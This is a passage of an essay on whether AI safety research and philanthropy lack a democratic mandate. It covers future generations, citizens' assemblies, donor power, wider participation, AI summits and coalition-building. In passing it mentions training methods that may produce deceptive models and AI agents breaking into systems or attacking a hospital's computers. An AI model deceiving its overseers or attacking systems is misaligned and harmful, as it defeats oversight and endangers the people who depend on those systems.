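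A worldwide vote might not help the people critics are most concerned about. Anna Stilz, one of the philosophers whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority can have a vote and still be too small to defend itself. The roughly 9 million speakers of Tigrinya, the language of the garbled medical translations, would have about one in 900 votes worldwide. A legal right to medical software that works in their language would protect them better, regardless of how the vote went.

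Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a rule that would give people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. This would favour a mother in a district without a doctor over an engineer in California, since she has more to lose from a delay in medical AI. It would also favour people who don't yet exist.

### The people who can't speak

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Critics appeal to it to limit the field's power, but taken literally it could give the field nearly all the power, because future people may be by far the largest group that decisions about extinction affect. If each of the 10¹⁶ future people in the longtermists' low estimate had a vote, everyone alive today would together hold fewer than one vote in a million (8.3 × 10⁹ / 10¹⁶ = 8.3 × 10⁻⁷). Somebody alive now would have to cast the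 rest, and longtermists would be the obvious candidates.

Future people can't choose or dismiss a delegate, so nobody could have formal authority to act for them. They might also want incompatible things. For example, a civilisation of digital minds would be unlikely to vote the same way as people in a contented world that had banned digital minds.

The hardest problem is that the decision helps determine who will exist. If humanity dies out next century, most of those 10¹⁶ people will never live, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be worse off for never having been born. Deciding whether to count them as affected means accepting or rejecting the total utilitarian's position in that dispute. A theory of democracy therefore can't settle how much future people count, because applying the theory requires an answer to that question first.

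Some governments take a more modest approach. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Such an advocate can remind a government of future people it might forget, without holding 99.9999% of the vote on their behalf.

### Letting the public choose which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group that has the power to make decisions and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. They conclude that existential-risk research is "decidedly elitist", and they propose to change both who does the research and who judges its recommendations. The field would recruit people with different values and beliefs and survey the public about the futures it wants. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear from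 experts and then deliberate, would examine proposed policies. The policies would then go to a wider pool of ordinary citizens for approval.

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for widening participation. The first is that humanity's survival is a shared project, so anyone who would exclude some people's views has to justify it. The second is that they expect diverse groups to judge better, though this relies partly on Hong and Page's disputed theorem. The third, and best, is that democracy can stop a terrible plan. A philosopher might calculate that a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic civilisation is worth a billion lives, but ordinary citizens are unlikely to agree because they could be among those who die.

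Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. The danger of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers available, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and countries with such powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier. But it is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that an emergency requires less democracy.

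Judging whether a training method produces deceptive models takes expertise that an assembly of laypeople lacks, but Cremer and Kemp don't need the assembly to do this. Engineers could estimate the danger and the assembly could decide how much delay it justified, although the engineers' own values may still affect their estimate. Mansbridge, who studied New England town meetings, thinks a random sample of Americans would govern less ably than the country's leaders, though perhaps not disastrously so, and she would not replace elected legislatures with one. Much less skill would be lost if assemblies only advised on decisions or approved them.

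Another objection is that voters neglect rare disasters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, give the example of pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At $2 each, the world would pay about $15 billion a year to avoid a loss of roughly $4 trillion, so the spending would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one such pandemic in 250 years. Governments didn't prepare adequately, and only a fraction of the money arrived even after Covid-19. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward spending on relief more than on preparation.

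Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Experts complain that the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and such fear does not suggest indifference to catastrophe. Both observations can be true if people worry about a danger when asked about it but seldom think of it otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe opinion about AI in this way. Many Americans are concerned about it, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. This favours assemblies over elections, because assembly members have to spend several days on the question and don't have to win votes afterwards.

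A more basic objection is that majorities have often been wrong. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery in Pennsylvania in the 1730s, would have made no progress if he had needed public approval first. But Lay was trying to persuade people, who were free to ignore him, and most did. Cremer and Kemp's demand becomes reasonable once people no longer have that freedom.

### When research and giving become power

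A chemist who tests a river needs nobody's permission to publish the results. Other chemists can check them and the town can ignore them. If she privately persuades the mayor to close a factory, the workers there have less chance to answer her, and they have even less if she also pays the salaries of the officials who advise him. This is true even if she is right about the river.

Donors can exercise power in the same sense by giving money away. Fung and Gray describe the Gates Foundation's work on AIDS in Botswana, which cost about $100 million. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics blame the foundation's much higher pay for drawing doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. It is hard to tell from national death rates how much of the rise the foundation caused, but the people who bore the risk had little say in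 the plan.

Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, whose chapter Fung and Gray summarise, think the foundation should have given them a voice even if nobody had been harmed, because donors who decide alone what is good for other adults treat those adults as less than equals. The argument applies only partly to AI safety. A grant for an interpretability paper imposes nothing on anyone, while a grant to an organisation that drafts legislation is closer to the Botswana case, although a legislature still has to pass the law. Donors have more direct power over grantees who have only one possible funder.

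Political spending will test this distinction. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks many employees who get rich from AI companies' coming share sales might spend the money on changing AI policy. He believes this could help Congress to act, but warns that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to use the money, and that concentrating it in so few groups will arouse suspicion. Opponents of regulation are spending too, and voters chose neither set of donors. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million.

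In September 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. But ordinary Americans don't control AI now. A few companies decide which systems to build, and people who never use those systems can still suffer if one of them attacks a hospital's computers. If acting without a mandate is the problem, building such a system needs more justification than warning about it does.

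The field can't blame the companies alone, because some of its own members helped found them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were extremely worried about climate change. An outsider who learned that might well think something had gone wrong.

### More people, or different priorities?

Several projects have tried to widen participation in AI safety. A project can change who attends without changing what they discuss, and attendance is easier to measure than changes in the discussion.

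Black in AI Safety and Ethics, a network that supports Black people entering either field, can reach people who would never have applied to a programme like MATS, whereas blinding applications helps only those who apply. If the network's members joined existing safety projects, the field would have more Black researchers but the same priorities. Members who led their own projects might take up work that safety researchers have left to others, such as checking whether safety filters treat African American English fairly.

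Groups outside the field's usual centres face a similar choice. They include ILINA in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa, Concordia AI in Beijing and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. A student in Buenos Aires who reads the same introductory texts and applies to the same funder as a student in Berkeley may well end up with the same project. That could be because the arguments are good or because nobody offered her an alternative. Local groups are most likely to change the agenda if they can choose their own questions and collect their own evidence.

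Orembo makes a similar argument about governments. Kenya has joined the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a scheme for supervising new uses of AI. But Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to test the advanced systems it imports, so it has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Orembo doubts that each of Africa's 54 countries could build its own institute. She proposes a regional one under the African Union, which would work with the local organisations that often hear about harms first.

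The International AI Safety Report, a review of research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with nominees from about 30 countries. The panel comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy and the worldwide gap in AI research. The February 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems and no longer gave those subjects their own sections. A narrower report may be more useful, especially when other bodies cover the rest. Still, the report's focus shifted away from the subjects critics care about even though it kept its international panel.

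The agenda of the AI summits changed a great deal in February 2026, when the Indian government hosted the meeting in New Delhi and wrote its programme. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all attended the British summit in 2023, where most of the discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk. In New Delhi, one of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others dealt with subjects such as skills, social inclusion, access to computing power and economic growth. Hosting a summit evidently gave a country more influence over the agenda than attending one. But a government that wants its industries to adopt AI has its own reasons to emphasise growth over risk, so the new programme may have served ministers better than data workers.

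The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In its preliminary report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, the panel found that the risks of AI fall disproportionately on the Global South and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, according to Orembo. This is a real change in content, but it may be due as much to the panel's broad remit as to its membership, since a panel drawn entirely from California would also have had to consider poor countries if given the same instructions.

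At the UN's Geneva dialogue on AI that month, Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places own most of the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks. Both raised the question of who defines safety, which the session was not meant to cover. The next dialogue, in New York, will be a better test because the organisers have now heard the complaint and could put it on the programme.

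Citizens' assemblies come closest to what Cremer and Kemp proposed. In early 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen people for their views on AI in the European Union. By then, negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act, so the panel could at most influence what came afterwards.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the resulting rules resembled Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules, and later gave its commercial models a principle based on the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities. The exercise asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build more powerful ones.

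### A big tent or a small one?

A field that lacks a mandate could try to earn one by becoming a popular movement. In March 2026, protesters against the AI race gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. An article in Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". The article argues that AI safety needs ordinary members and will find them among people who worry about their jobs, their children or a data centre near their homes.

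There is some evidence that warning about extinction is a poor way to recruit people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. But few organisations have tried other approaches. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on activism or building coalitions.

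AI as Normal Technology points out that, in September 2026, Coxon's prediction of extinction received many times the coverage that the summer's break-ins by AI agents did. Hacks are in the news every day, and these had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the thought of everyone dying is hard to ignore. Warnings of extinction may therefore attract attention but do little to get people to a meeting. The British trial took place before Coxon resigned, so a repeat might find a different result.

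Anton Leicht, who wrote *The Flood*, doubts that the field should build a mass movement. He told Transformer that a campaign trying to address everyone's concerns would drop existential risk, and that the field could lose its reputation for expertise if a campaign were badly run. He also thinks popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever has organised will shape the laws.

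*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a related case for discipline. It imagines an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth but posts constantly about planning rules between interviews. People would start to wonder how worried she really was. The essay says similar indiscipline helped make climate change a partisan issue in the United States. One commenter answered that AI safety had lost more by keeping its distance from the left, because people with a left-wing suspicion of profit would have been slower to join the AI companies. The author replied that Republicans hold power in Washington and that several prominent ones are worried about AI.

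The astronomer example is a good argument against campaigning on housing, but a weaker one against campaigning on jobs or deepfakes, which AI does affect. The climate change example is also less clear than it looks because, by the essay's own account, fossil-fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars making the issue partisan, and they might have succeeded however disciplined the campaigners were.

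Narayanan and Kapoor would build a coalition on a different basis. They think most people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings may harm the cause of safety. Yet they agree with the field that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes, and they take seriously the possibility of a cyberattack that brings down much of the internet. People who expect superintelligence within five years could join people who never expect it in campaigning for hospitals that keep working when the network fails. Such a coalition would be large, but its agenda would leave out anything that only believers in superintelligence would want, including a treaty to stop anyone from building it.

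Transformer's larger coalition has a different problem. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and wants to recruit worried parents and opponents of data centres, says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". That destination is preventing extinction, which he chose before the new members arrived. Transformer suggests the field may have to give up some control over its story. A family might join because of the data centre behind the school. If the members then voted to spend their money on fighting data centres and none of it on superintelligence, the organisers would have to decide whether the vote was binding.
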